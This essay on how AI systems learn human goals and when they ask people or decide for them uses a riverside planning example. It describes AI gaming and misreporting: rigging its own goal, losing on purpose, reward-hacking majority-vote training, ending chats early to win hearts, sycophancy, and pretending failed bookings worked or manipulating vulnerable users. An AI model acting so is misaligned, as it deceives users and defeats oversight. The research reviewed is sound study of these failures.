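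To define the weaker property, let e(h) be the average of the reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from every point h<sub>m</sub> that the learner could reach,

Σ<sub>h</sub> P(h | h<sub>m</sub>, π, ξ) · e(h)

is the same for every policy π. So whatever the learner does, it expects to end up with the same goal on average. In the middle case that average is half banking and half medicine, whichever parent the child asks. In the riggable case it is all banking or all medicine.

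Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If they allow enough possible environments, they can construct, for any unriggable process, an uninfluenceable one with the same average goals and therefore the same best behaviour. But the constructed goals can be odd. In the middle case, where both parents would say "banker", the goal becomes one and a half times the banking reward minus half the medical reward, which neither parent recommended.

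### Losing at chess on purpose

An unriggable learner can still manipulate what it learns. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent will play at chess. The agent is rewarded for a white win if it plays white and for a black win if it plays black. Before the toss, it may take an action that swaps the two rewards but not the sides.

With or without the swap, the agent's goal has an even chance of being a win for white, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, an agent playing white gets its reward when black wins, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent should swap. Each goal comes up as often as before, but always in the situation where it is easiest to achieve.

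### Accepting a sure loss

Riggable learning can be worse. Take the case where the mother says "banker" and the father "doctor", and add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever goal the child ends up with:

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Score by the banking goal | 9 | 10 |
| Score by the medical goal | 0 | 1 |
| Goal the child ends up with | Banking | Medicine |
| Reward the child gets | 9 | 1 |

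Asking the father scores higher on both goals. The child still asks the mother, because asking her scores 9 on the easy goal, while asking him scores only 1 on the hard one.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that a learning process is riggable exactly when its goals can be relabelled so that the best policy accepts a sure loss. Relabelling replaces the goals with others but keeps the way answers lead to them. The best policy for an unriggable process therefore never accepts a sure loss. Some riggable learners also refuse one with the goals they actually have, and would accept it only if those goals were relabelled.

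An AI might behave like this with the riverside. It could spend weeks consulting people it already knows want houses, because their answers would entitle it to pursue the easier goal, even though the delay makes every possible plan worse.

### Making the goal depend on what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the goal by an answer that the learner can't affect. In their example, an agent told to pursue the goal that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't change that goal. If it is told to pursue whatever goal the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. But if it has to pursue the goal that the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by tampering, because a message it puts there itself is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

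The same method works for any learning process. The designer picks a default policy π, and the goal becomes whatever that policy would have led to:

P(R | η<sub>π</sub>, μ) = Σ<sub>h</sub> P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h, ρ)

For the riverside, the goal could be the share of housing that residents would have named in the town clerk's usual survey. The AI could still talk to a housing association, but it would gain only a little evidence about what the survey would have found.

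Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid. The father stands one square to the agent's left and the mother two squares to its right, with money above the agent and a stethoscope below. The money is worth 10 by the banking goal and the stethoscope 1 by the medical goal, while each move costs 0.1. An agent that has asked neither parent gives each goal half weight. The default policy is to go to the mother, so the counterfactual agent's goal is whatever she would say. Both agents learned by trial and error, with 1,000 training runs for each set-up:

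| What the parents will say | What the ordinary agent does | Its reward by its own reckoning | Its reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either thing, independently | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
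| The same thing, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the ordinary agent asks the mother a pointless question. It already knows her answer, but its goal changes only if she gives it. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoids asking so that its goal stays the same. Until it hears the answer, the money still counts for half of 10.

These results don't show that the remedy finds the right goal. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct because their default policy was to visit her, but a default of visiting the father would have been just as uninfluenceable. The remedy moves the choice of question from the AI to whoever picks the default.

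Making the learning process unriggable also makes the goal harder to correct. Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process people can modify while it runs will be riggable, so an unriggable one must be carefully specified in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". They leave open whether a compromise could be almost unriggable and still easy to change.

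### Whether current systems do this

The theory concerns a learner that plans ahead and pursues its goal while still learning what the goal is. Developers have usually fitted a reward function first and then trained a model on it, which weakens the model's incentive to pick questions that suit it. A company that keeps retraining a model on reactions to its latest version brings the two stages closer together.

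Several studies described here show parts of the mechanism by which an AI could choose a question because the likely answer would give it an easier goal, but none shows a deployed AI doing this.

The closest demonstration uses a model's own answers as the training target, rather than human ones. When developers lack correct answers to a set of problems, they can have a model attempt each problem many times and reward the attempts that match the majority answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, trained this way on science problems. On a problem about how much sugar to dissolve in water, its working reached the correct 68.4 grams, but its final answer was 0. It also answered 0 to an unrelated problem about a spinning wheel. It got full reward both times because all its attempts agreed.

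That model had changed its target to one that was easier to hit, much as the child does by asking the mother. It may not have planned this, since training reinforces whatever scores well. More often, according to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), such training makes a model settle on the answer it favoured at the start, right or wrong. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), describes safeguards that reduce the problem but still base the reward on the model's own answers.

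### Training on users' reactions

When people supply the feedback, models learn to get more of it, sometimes in ways that don't help. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta trained a chatbot partly to attract heart reactions, then tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users. The version with the strongest training got 28 per cent more hearts. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent, because users often give a heart at the end of a conversation and the chatbot had begun to end conversations early.

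Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a question about half as often as the original did. Training on reactions can therefore change how much an AI asks without anyone intending it. The questions counted included general offers of further help, so the result doesn't show what would happen to clarifying questions.

OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o in April 2025. An update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, and the model became so sycophantic that the company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names the ratings as a likely contributor. Users in a small trial had liked the new version, so their reactions did not reveal the problem.

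In both cases, the AI's goal stayed the same. A heart counted for as much at the end as at the start, and the model found easier ways to get one. In riggable learning, by contrast, the AI changes which goal counts.

An earlier experiment came nearer to that. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users. In one set-up, the user wanted to book a trip but the booking tool failed. The model learned to pretend that the booking had worked or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A question like that steers the user from a goal the AI can't achieve to one it can.

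In another set-up, only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage their habits, while giving nearly everyone else proper advice. An AI that slanted its questions only for people who were easy to sway would likewise look fair on average. Filtering out bad conversations with a second model helped in some set-ups but led to subtler manipulation in others. The researchers designed these situations to reward manipulation, so the results show that training can produce it but don't measure how often it happens with real people.

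### Who gives the answers

A company choosing whose feedback to use is like the child choosing between parents. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of identical models on made-up feedback based on real opinion surveys. In each pair, one copy's feedback came from an audience that was 90 per cent Democrats, and the other's from an audience that was 90 per cent Republicans. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two copies chose different answers 12 to 41 per cent of the time, depending on the model. In every run, the differences followed party lines on average.

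These models had no control over who was in their audiences, but people do seem to sort themselves. In an earlier experiment that Törnberg and colleagues draw on, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The researchers suggest that this could become a spiral in which models drift towards their users and so attract more people like them. They have only simulated that spiral, and they made the 90 per cent audiences deliberately extreme.

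Pooling the feedback largely prevented the split. In a smaller test, with one model and one run per condition, the copies differed on 31.9 per cent of questions when each learned from its own audience and on 3.8 per cent when both learned from the whole population. This is like making the child ask both parents and combine their answers, so the child can't gain by choosing which parent to ask.

### Whether agents avoid asking

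An AI could also rig its goal by not asking, like the agent that took the money. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports that agents acted without confirmation after training with simulated users. A simpler explanation for this similar behavior is that training may have rewarded finished tasks, making confirmation seem like wasted effort. Researchers could test between the two explanations by checking whether an agent asks less when the likely answer would give it a harder job.

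Developers can remove the incentive if they know the user's goal in advance. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write clarifying questions. They rewarded it when the reply made the user's true goal more probable by the model's own estimate, so it got no reward for a reply that pointed to an easier goal.

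The model could still game the reward when the simulated user revealed the goal in reply to a vague question. Deng and colleagues therefore made the simulated user give information only in reply to specific, relevant questions. On simulated shop and airline tasks, an agent succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time with the trained model's questions, compared with 15.4 per cent with no questions and 14.9 per cent with an untrained model's. Nobody could set up this reward for the riverside, because nobody has written down what the town wants.

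### When there is no earlier answer to find

The counterfactual remedy assumes that the answers people would give without the AI are a good guide to what it should do. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when an AI can change what people want. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who would rather not see them. The first showing scores −100 but turns him into a believer, and each later one scores 100. If the AI adds up Bob's reactions as they happen, converting him produces a positive total by the third showing.

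Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which of a person's preferences an AI should serve, and find a flaw in each. One resembles the counterfactual remedy, because it uses the preferences people would have had if the AI had done nothing. This approach excludes the AI helping anyone reach a better view. It can also do harm. If a man's great ambition is to be a poet but he would hate the life, an AI serving the ambition he would have had anyway would push him into it.

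A stricter rule lets the AI act only if every version of the person would be at least as well off, by that version's own standards, as if the AI had done nothing. Often, the only policy that satisfies this rule is to do nothing. These are theoretical results about simple cases. In practice, according to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), existing methods of training language models on human preferences consider only immediate preferences and don't penalise an AI for making those preferences worse over time.

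The difficulty is greatest when people have no settled view. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research showing that people often form preferences while answering, and conclude that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation". Making a choice can also change what people like, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. People asked an open question they have never considered are likely to have such preferences.

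Suppose the riverside council has never thought about the share of housing. There may still be a fact about what it would have told the clerk, so the AI's goal can be uninfluenceable. But that answer could have depended on how the clerk framed the question, so it wouldn't show a view the council already held. The remedy would also make the AI ignore anything the council later learned from the AI's projections of rents and flooding, even if the projections were accurate and changed the council's mind for good reasons.

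Before the AI starts work, the town can still decide whom to ask, how to word the questions and what information to show people first. The AI then can't change the goal, although a different procedure might have produced a different goal.

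## Letting people decide whether to decide

The riverside council may not want to answer any of these questions. It has a school budget to pass, and it may be content to let the AI pick any lawful share of housing. If so, an AI that won't start until the council names a figure is overriding the council's decision to let someone else choose.

### Why forcing a choice can be paternalistic

*Requiring Active Choosing is a Form of Paternalism* (Sunstein, 2014) argues that people who dislike paternalism, who tend to favour asking people to choose, are often mistaken to do so. Sunstein counts an institution as paternalistic if it doubts that people's own choices will be good for them and tries to change those choices for their benefit. His other premise is that some people choose not to choose, and they may do so because they are busy, know little about the subject, fear regretting the result,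 or simply dislike choosing. Some pay an expert to decide for them. Others have never said they would rather not choose, but would say so if asked.

The usual objections to paternalism also apply to forcing a choice on people who would rather not make one. John Stuart Mill argued that individuals know far more about their own interests than outsiders do. If so, someone who would rather leave her pension to a specialist probably also knows better than outsiders whether that suits her. Other critics object that overriding an adult's decision insults her dignity, even if she has decided badly, and this objection also covers her decision to delegate.

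On this definition, whether requiring a choice is paternalistic depends on the motive. Sunstein doesn't count a compulsory question about organ donation as paternalistic, because its purpose is to help other people. An employer is paternalistic if it makes new staff pick a pension plan because choosing is good for them. An AI isn't paternalistic if it asks about the riverside because it can't tell what the council wants, but it would be if it could guess well and withheld the plan because councillors ought to think for themselves.

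Delegating can also be a mistake. The effort of learning about a subject comes now and the benefit comes later, so the present bias that kept employees out of pension plans can lead people to hand over decisions. Sunstein replies that there is no general reason to expect more mistakes about whether to choose than about what to choose. He adds that people tend to be overconfident, so someone who thinks she would choose badly may well be right. This defends people who delegate because they lack knowledge better than it defends those who delegate because they find the form tedious.

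His test, in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014), is to compare the burdens of deciding, such as time and worry, with the harm from errors. The pension savings formulas described earlier are one way to make this comparison. The result can differ between decisions within a single plan. The council might need a whole evening to agree on a share of housing, but a bad share could last a century. For the benches, the discussion would probably be a greater burden than a mistake.

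### How much people want to delegate

Sunstein also surveyed people about "predictive shopping", in which a seller uses someone's past choices to buy things for her without waiting for an order. He reports in a working paper that most people rejected it and preferred to choose for themselves.

The answers depended on who was asked. *Affording Choice*, Doerfler's review of Sunstein's later book, describes a question about a system that would notice when household goods had run out and buy more. Harvard undergraduates overwhelmingly said yes. Online survey workers and a nationally representative sample were much less keen. Sunstein suggested that the students might be more comfortable with such technology or especially dislike shopping.

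Doerfler suspects they simply had more money. He cites a Federal Reserve study in which 47 per cent of Americans could not cover a $400 emergency, or would have to borrow or sell something to do so. Someone in that position may need to think about when to spend $20 on toilet paper. If he is right, an AI can't tell from the task alone whether a decision is too small to ask about.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of various tasks they would want it to do if it could do them completely. People were more willing to hand over travel and communication than health, mental health or professional work. They wanted more automation where they trusted the agent, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and less where they feared that life would become less fulfilling. Privacy worries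 made no clear difference once the analysis accounted for the other factors.

Participants who were open to some automation also described how the AI should work. In about 66 per cent of these descriptions, they asked for help or collaboration, and in 48 per cent they asked the AI to do the task itself; some asked for both. They explicitly reserved the right to review, approve or decide in only 8.8 per cent. But nobody had prompted them to mention approval, and they were imagining an agent rather than using one that could spend their money.

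Few people seem to want either extreme. Wheeler and colleagues cite Shao and colleagues' audit of 844 work tasks, in which workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. On nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more control than experts thought technically necessary.

### The case for making people choose

One reason to make people choose is that they learn from it and develop their own values. Sunstein accepts that this can count in favour of active choosing, but points out that making people choose in order to build their character is still paternalism. He is right, though a defender can agree and argue that this kind of paternalism is justified.

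The evidence that an AI's questions build judgement is thin. Wheeler and colleagues cite one study in which office workers who were more confident in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking, and another in which young professionals felt less accomplished when ChatGPT took the challenge out of their work. Both studies relied on self-reports, and neither tested whether answering questions improves people's decisions.

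Doerfler doubts that overloaded people learn much by choosing. Someone facing thousands of films often falls back on a familiar one. People are more likely to learn when they see the results of their choice and will face a similar decision again. A council planning the first of six sites could learn from it, but a user who picks a file format once probably learns nothing useful.

Another argument is that some decisions should not be delegated. Sunstein agrees about extreme cases, such as selling oneself into slavery, and thinks the same may be true of choosing a spouse or a religion. He also objects to a system that would cast people's votes for the party they chose last time. Doerfler replies that many real voters hardly think about their choice either. That shows that voting doesn't guarantee thought, but even a careless voter has personally cast a vote, unlike someone whose vote was predicted.

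The third argument is MacKay and Robinson's objection, mentioned earlier, to presuming that people consent to organ donation. MacKay and Saylor explain in *Nudging in Donation Policies* that the objection rests on the idea that people are autonomous when they run their lives according to reasons they accept. On this view, respecting people means engaging with those reasons, not relying on their tendency to leave things as they are.

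MacKay and Robinson call this "pro tanto" wrong, meaning it counts against the policy but other considerations, such as the number of organs, may outweigh it. They apply the same label to mandated choice, which MacKay describes as coercive in *The Ethics of Organ Donor Registration Policies* (2016). But mandated choice removes only the freedom not to state a preference, a freedom MacKay considers worth very little. An opt-out default influences whether someone becomes a donor, so it can be a much more serious wrong if the influence is strong.

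Morar and Kelly, in *Nudging and the Ecological and Social Roots of Human Agency*, argue that mandated choice is not coercive, because anyone who objects to the question can live without a driving licence. But Sunstein thinks requiring a choice is strongly coercive when people can't easily do without what is withheld until they choose, and he gives a driving licence as an example.

Sunstein replied to MacKay and Robinson in *Autonomy by Default*. He argues that a printer set to double-sided by default violates nobody's autonomy, and that having to choose every setting would use up attention people need for more important things. He objects only to defaults that impose losses requiring explicit consent, which for him include money as well as organs, as when a tax office gives 1 per cent of everyone's after-tax income to charity unless they opt out. MacKay answered that even if a default leaves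 people freer to run their lives, the way it gets its result can still fail to respect them.

The two sides would agree about many of an AI's decisions. Sharing a user's notes takes some of her privacy, so Sunstein's principle suggests asking her first. Neither side would much mind an AI choosing the typeface of a report. They disagree more about defaults that take nothing from people but work because few notice them. If an AI silently sets the share of housing at the figure the council would probably have picked, Sunstein has less reason to object than MacKay.

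### Five arrangements between asking and deciding

An AI doesn't have to choose between settling everything and asking about everything. Several arrangements divide the work differently:

| Arrangement | What the council decides | What the AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified active choosing | Whether to name a share or take the AI's figure | The figure on offer |
| Personalised default | Nothing, unless it objects | A figure predicted from the council's past decisions |
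| Standing instructions | A rule, before any work starts | How the rule applies to each case |
| Approval of a whole plan | Whether to accept, change or reject the plan | Everything the council leaves unchanged |
| Provisional default | Whether to keep the figure at a later review | The figure until then |

### Simplified active choosing

Sunstein hoped that many institutions would adopt simplified active choosing. It suits a mixed group, because people who care can make the choice themselves and the rest can take the default.

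Suppose that each person loses 1 unit of welfare by choosing. The default suits 60 per cent of people, who lose only 0.3 units by taking it, but the other 40 per cent lose 3. Working out whether to choose loses each person 0.2. The average loss is 1.38 if everyone gets the default and 1 if everyone has to choose. If people know which group they belong to, the average loss under simplified active choosing is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.78.

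The advantage disappears if people misjudge how well the default suits them. If half the people it suits badly accept it anyway, the average cost rises to 1.18, and requiring a choice works better. So people need to know what the default is before they accept it. The council learns much more from being asked "Shall I use 60 per cent?" than "Shall I choose for you?"

New York's donor form, which has a "skip this question" option, comes close to this arrangement. The form had no clear effect on registration, so there is no evidence here that giving people an explicit way to avoid deciding leads many unregistered supporters to sign up. This result doesn't show whether people were happier with the form.

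### Personalised defaults and prediction

A personalised default removes even the small burden of deciding whether to decide. In *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, Sunstein (2012) argues that an accurate personalised default is better than active choosing in most respects, as long as people can trust whoever sets it and can opt out, but he notes that they learn nothing from it. In 2014, he saw a good argument that the strongest reason to make shoppers choose was that no algorithm could reliably predict what they wanted.

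Better prediction therefore weakens the case for asking. In the earlier example, a wrong guess loses 10 and asking loses 1. If people always answer correctly, the AI should ask when it is less than 90 per cent sure. If knowing the user raises its accuracy from 70 to 95 per cent, it should stop asking. It would still get about two in 40 such decisions wrong, and the user wouldn't know which two.

Researchers have begun to build "digital twins", language models set up to answer as a particular person would. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) examines how well their answers compare with people's own. Matching someone's survey answers is easier than predicting a decision she has never faced. Even a person's past decisions can be a poor guide to her next one. In Kessler and Roth's organ donation study, an AI that predicted everyone would repeat their last decision would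 have been right about almost every donor but wrong about more than a quarter of non-donors.

Personalised defaults can also trap people in their past choices. Doerfler suggests giving the algorithm a "diversity quotient" so that, for example, a science-fiction fan occasionally gets a Scandinavian film. This might expose her to more new things than she would find for herself. But unless she sets the amount and kind of variety herself, the designer or the AI is making another judgement for her.

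A default can also produce misleading evidence for itself. Suppose an AI is 70 per cent sure that a user wants A rather than B, and makes A the default. People who want A keep it, but so do three-quarters of those who want B, because they don't get round to changing it. If the user keeps A, the AI should become only about 76 per cent sure that she wants it. If it instead treats keeping A as a deliberate answer, and assumes such answers are right nine times in ten, it will become about 95 per cent sure. It will then stop asking, although it has learned very little. An AI should therefore record a user's choices separately from the defaults she left unchanged.

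In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) now proposes AI "Choice Engines" that would help people overcome biases and a lack of information while leaving them free to choose. He warns that self-interested designers could exploit the same biases, and calls for legal safeguards. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* argues that Choice Engines are most dangerous if they work, because Mill's case for free choice rests on the chooser knowing best, and an AI that knows better undermines that case.

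This objection also applies to Sunstein's defence of delegation, which relies on Mill to argue that people know when to delegate. The remaining argument is that the decision belongs to them even if an AI could make it better. A perfect forecast of what the council would say about the riverside might save everyone an evening, but the council would still not have decided anything.

### Standing instructions

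People can instead give an AI rules in advance. Anthropic lets users of its Claude apps choose whether each type of action is always allowed, needs approval or is blocked. A user might let Claude read her calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. She then decides once instead of answering many prompts, and she does so before she is tired or in a hurry.

Rules fail when a case differs from what the person imagined. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used an agent called OpenClaw for five tasks. They rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting on a five-point scale. The average was 4.65 for emailing a professor and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks, which included finding a file and checking an assignment before submission. All 20 complained that the agent had sent the email without asking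 first.

One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review in case there was something to add or remove. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret": people accept that the agent did the job competently but wish it had got their approval first. They suspect the regret arose because the email reached another person and couldn't be unsent. The tasks differed in other ways too, and the sample was small, so the study can't isolate the cause. Still, someone who tells an agent to send an email before it is written clearly hasn't approved the finished text.

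More detailed rules would cover more cases, but Pochampally and colleagues warn that people faced with too many settings may allow everything or block everything. They also mention that an agent could infer the rules from what a user has approved before. This would save the user effort, but if she approves most prompts by reflex, the agent will infer rules she never considered.

For the riverside, the council could let the AI choose materials and furniture but require it to ask before putting anything on the flood meadow. The AI would still have to judge whether a car park counts as furniture, or whether a raised path counts as building on the meadow. It should ask when in doubt, because the council would have little control if the AI interpreted the rule in its own favor.

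### Approving a whole plan

People approve a plan after they have given instructions, when they can see what the AI intends to do. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the user can review and edit the whole plan before anything happens. Anthropic says this moves oversight from single steps to overall strategy, where it finds users most want to exercise judgement. Users reject plans far more often than single commands, whether or not they read them carefully.

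In an experiment cited by both Wheeler and colleagues and Pochampally and colleagues, 248 people used a language-model agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and making payments. The quality of the plan affected both how much people trusted the agent and how well they and the agent performed together. Plans that looked plausible but contained subtle errors could easily lead people to misjudge the agent, so people may approve a plan because it looks tidy.

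A plan also ties decisions together. Suppose the council values the AI's new riverside path at 5, but thinks the plan's share of housing makes it worse by 3. If the only alternative is no plan, the council will approve it, although it would have changed the share of housing if asked about it separately. This gives the AI some of the power of an agenda-setter with a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Letting the council edit each part reduces that power, provided the AI marks which parts of the plan it chose freely and which follow from the law or the brief.

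Approval can't cover what nobody foresaw. If the builders find an old sewer under the path, the AI's next step depends on whether the council approved that exact route or any path to the water. This is easier to settle without another meeting if the plan gives the purpose of each part.

### Provisional defaults

A provisional default lets work continue while leaving the decision open. The AI tells the council that it has assumed 60 per cent, keeps the figure easy to change, and sets a date to review it. This goes further than stating an assumption, because with a review date the council doesn't have to remember to come back to the figure.

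Simply telling people about a default may do little to weaken its effect. Morar and Kelly cite an experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues on advance medical directives, in which disclosing the default barely reduced its influence. People may have been content with the default, or knowing about it may not have made the decision any easier.

People may also fail to reverse a default even when they are free to and would benefit. After a US federal lawsuit against a company called Suntasia, a court required the company to let its subscribers choose whether to continue. Some would lose their subscriptions unless they asked to keep them, and 99.8 per cent of these subscriptions ended. Others had to phone or post a form to cancel, and only 36.4 per cent did, although cancelling was clearly the better choice according to Carnegie Mellon University, whose researchers took part in the study.

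People may also grow attached to what a default gives them. Sunstein asked about 75 law students how much salary they would give up for two extra weeks of holiday, and the median answer was $6,000. He told a similar number that the law already gave them those weeks unless they waived them, and their median price for waiving them was $13,000. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that a review isn't neutral. By the time the council reconsiders the 60 per cent, it may feel that it would be losing the homes in the drawings.

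One remedy is to make the default expire. The AI could remove the 60 per cent from the plan on the review date, so that the plan can't go forward until the council names a share. Inaction would then no longer keep the AI's figure in place. Defaults shouldn't expire where a lapse would do harm, as with backups or flood pumps. A review date also doesn't help once the decision is irreversible, so the share should stay provisional only until building starts.

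### The offer to delegate is also a question

All of these arrangements except a silent personalised default involve asking people something, if only whether they want to decide. Sunstein admits that this imposes a choice too, since some people would rather not choose whether to choose. Asking them whether they want that question would add another, so at some point somebody has to set a rule without asking.

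The wording of the offer also frames the choice. In one of Sunstein's own examples, people are asked whether they want to choose their phone settings or accept ones that "seem to work best for most people", which amounts to recommending the default. The same arrangement could be offered as "Do you want to choose your settings, or shall the manufacturer choose them?", but fewer people would probably accept the default.

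Pochampally and colleagues cite research by Adam and colleagues suggesting that people feel more in control and more satisfied when they start the delegation themselves, and may resist when the system proposes it. An AI that keeps offering to take over could therefore annoy users who would have happily delegated without being prompted.

The effort a choice takes can steer people as much as its wording. If the council must answer 40 questions to decide for itself but can delegate with one click, it may delegate just to avoid the questions. An AI that scores better on goals it sets for itself would have a reason to make the questionnaire long. A fairer offer would let the council decide the share of housing and delegate the rest.

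Finally, the AI needs to decide what it will do if the council doesn't reply. If it uses its own figure, the offer was in effect notice of a default, and if it waits for an answer, the offer has become a mandated choice. The AI should tell the council in advance which it will do, how much of the decision the council is handing over and for how long. It might write, "Please name a share of housing by Friday. Otherwise I'll use 40 per cent, the median in last year's residents' survey, for the first draft only, and ask you again before the plan goes to a vote."

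## Asking about choices that affect everyone

A councillor who lets an AI choose her phone settings gives up only her own say. If the council lets the AI choose the share of housing by the river, or picks a share itself, the result also binds residents who would have chosen differently and children too young to vote.

A public choice also removes the usual remedy for a bad default, which is to opt out. An employee who dislikes her pension plan's savings rate can change her own rate, but a resident who wants 30 per cent housing has to persuade the town, because the site can have only one plan. Personalised defaults can't help for the same reason.

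Some choices about AI behaviour are private, such as how formal a user's assistant should be, and she can make these herself. Others affect the public, such as what the assistant tells voters before an election. She can't make that choice for other voters, although their votes affect her.

To settle a public question, somebody has to put it, choose whom to ask, inform them, combine their answers and decide what happens in the meantime. An AI could take part in every step:

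| Step | What an AI could do | What the town should still control |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the question | Draft several versions | Which version people answer |
| Choosing whom to ask | Draw a random sample and translate the invitations | Which groups the sample has to include |
| Informing people | Explain rents and flood risks | Whose evidence the AI uses |
| Combining answers | Count votes or draft a joint statement | The counting rule |
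| Acting in the meantime | Keep to the fallback and flag steps that nobody could undo | The fallback itself |

### Who may put the question

The designers of a first public consultation have to start before any public process exists to approve their procedure. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in *Living constitutions*, using Denmark as their example. They imagine a national AI model trained on a written constitution of values and rules that citizens help to write and revise. They think designers should go ahead without that approval, but state who gave them the job and how much power citizens will have.

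People who are asked about a shared decision can have very different amounts of power over it. Beltoft and colleagues use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of participation. At the bottom, organisers stage a consultation to justify a decision they have already made. In the middle, they ask for people's views but don't have to act on them. At the top, citizens share the decision or make it themselves.

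In the team's simulations, the constitution stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three-quarters of the committee that settled the text acted in good faith. Its stability therefore depends heavily on who picks the committee.

When an AI company consults the public, it usually keeps the final decision. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a critique of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, objects to this and adds that such a thorough document appears to resolve questions the public should still be debating. But a company that releases a model has to give it some behaviour, even if the document is vaguer. Beltoft and colleagues point out that training on people's ratings leaves the model's values unstated, whereas people can read a written document and argue with it.

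### Whom AI developers have asked

In an early exercise in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public views on AI, asked a roughly representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), people could vote on existing rules or add their own.

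Two years later, OpenAI sought views on its Model Spec from about 1,000 people in 19 countries. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), each participant ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings, without reading the Model Spec. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

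OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, then adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. It never showed the final proposals to the participants, so it can't be sure that the new rules match what they meant. It had also chosen the prompts itself, and participants had to be able to read English.

The exercise also used private preferences for a public choice. Participants judged which reply they liked best in one conversation, while OpenAI had to decide what the model should do in all conversations. Its reviewers also considered risks that nobody can see in a single exchange, such as mass manipulation. A participant who had considered those risks might have ranked the replies differently.

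Deliberative polls try to address this by informing people before they answer. A representative sample reads balanced briefing material, questions experts, discusses the subject in small groups and answers a survey before and after. Stanford University ran one about AI agents in November 2025 with companies including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere, and 503 people in the United States and India took part. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants preferred agents that ask users about cultural norms over agents that make assumptions. They were also more open to medical and financial uses if the agent needed approval before completing an action.

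Those answers support active choice, but people who want an agent to ask may still not read its questions, as happened with the approval prompts in Claude Code. The announcement also doesn't name any product that a company changed as a result.

The Collective Intelligence Project runs regular surveys called Global Dialogues. Its *Democracy and AI* gives a 2025 total of more than 10,000 people in six rounds, while its *How the World Lives with AI* gives more than 6,000 in seven rounds for the same year. The organization reports that Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes used the results to test their assumptions and plan evaluations.

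In one study, 58 per cent of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. Those who agreed can delegate only their own say in how a town is run, so their agreement doesn't settle whether an AI should run it.

Other consultations let anyone take part. California opened its online programme to every resident in May 2026, and *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) reports that participants most strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting safety rules. Open invitations tend to attract people who already care about the subject. A random sample can include people who would never volunteer, but it leaves nearly everyone else without a say.

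Using AI to run a consultation may also change who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. A town that used AI to consult residents about AI could therefore lose the critics it most needs to hear from.

### Letting an AI draft the group's view

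Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine chooses its group statements through a simulated election. One language model drafts many statements from the members' private opinions, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winning statement. Members then criticise that statement, and the system drafts again.

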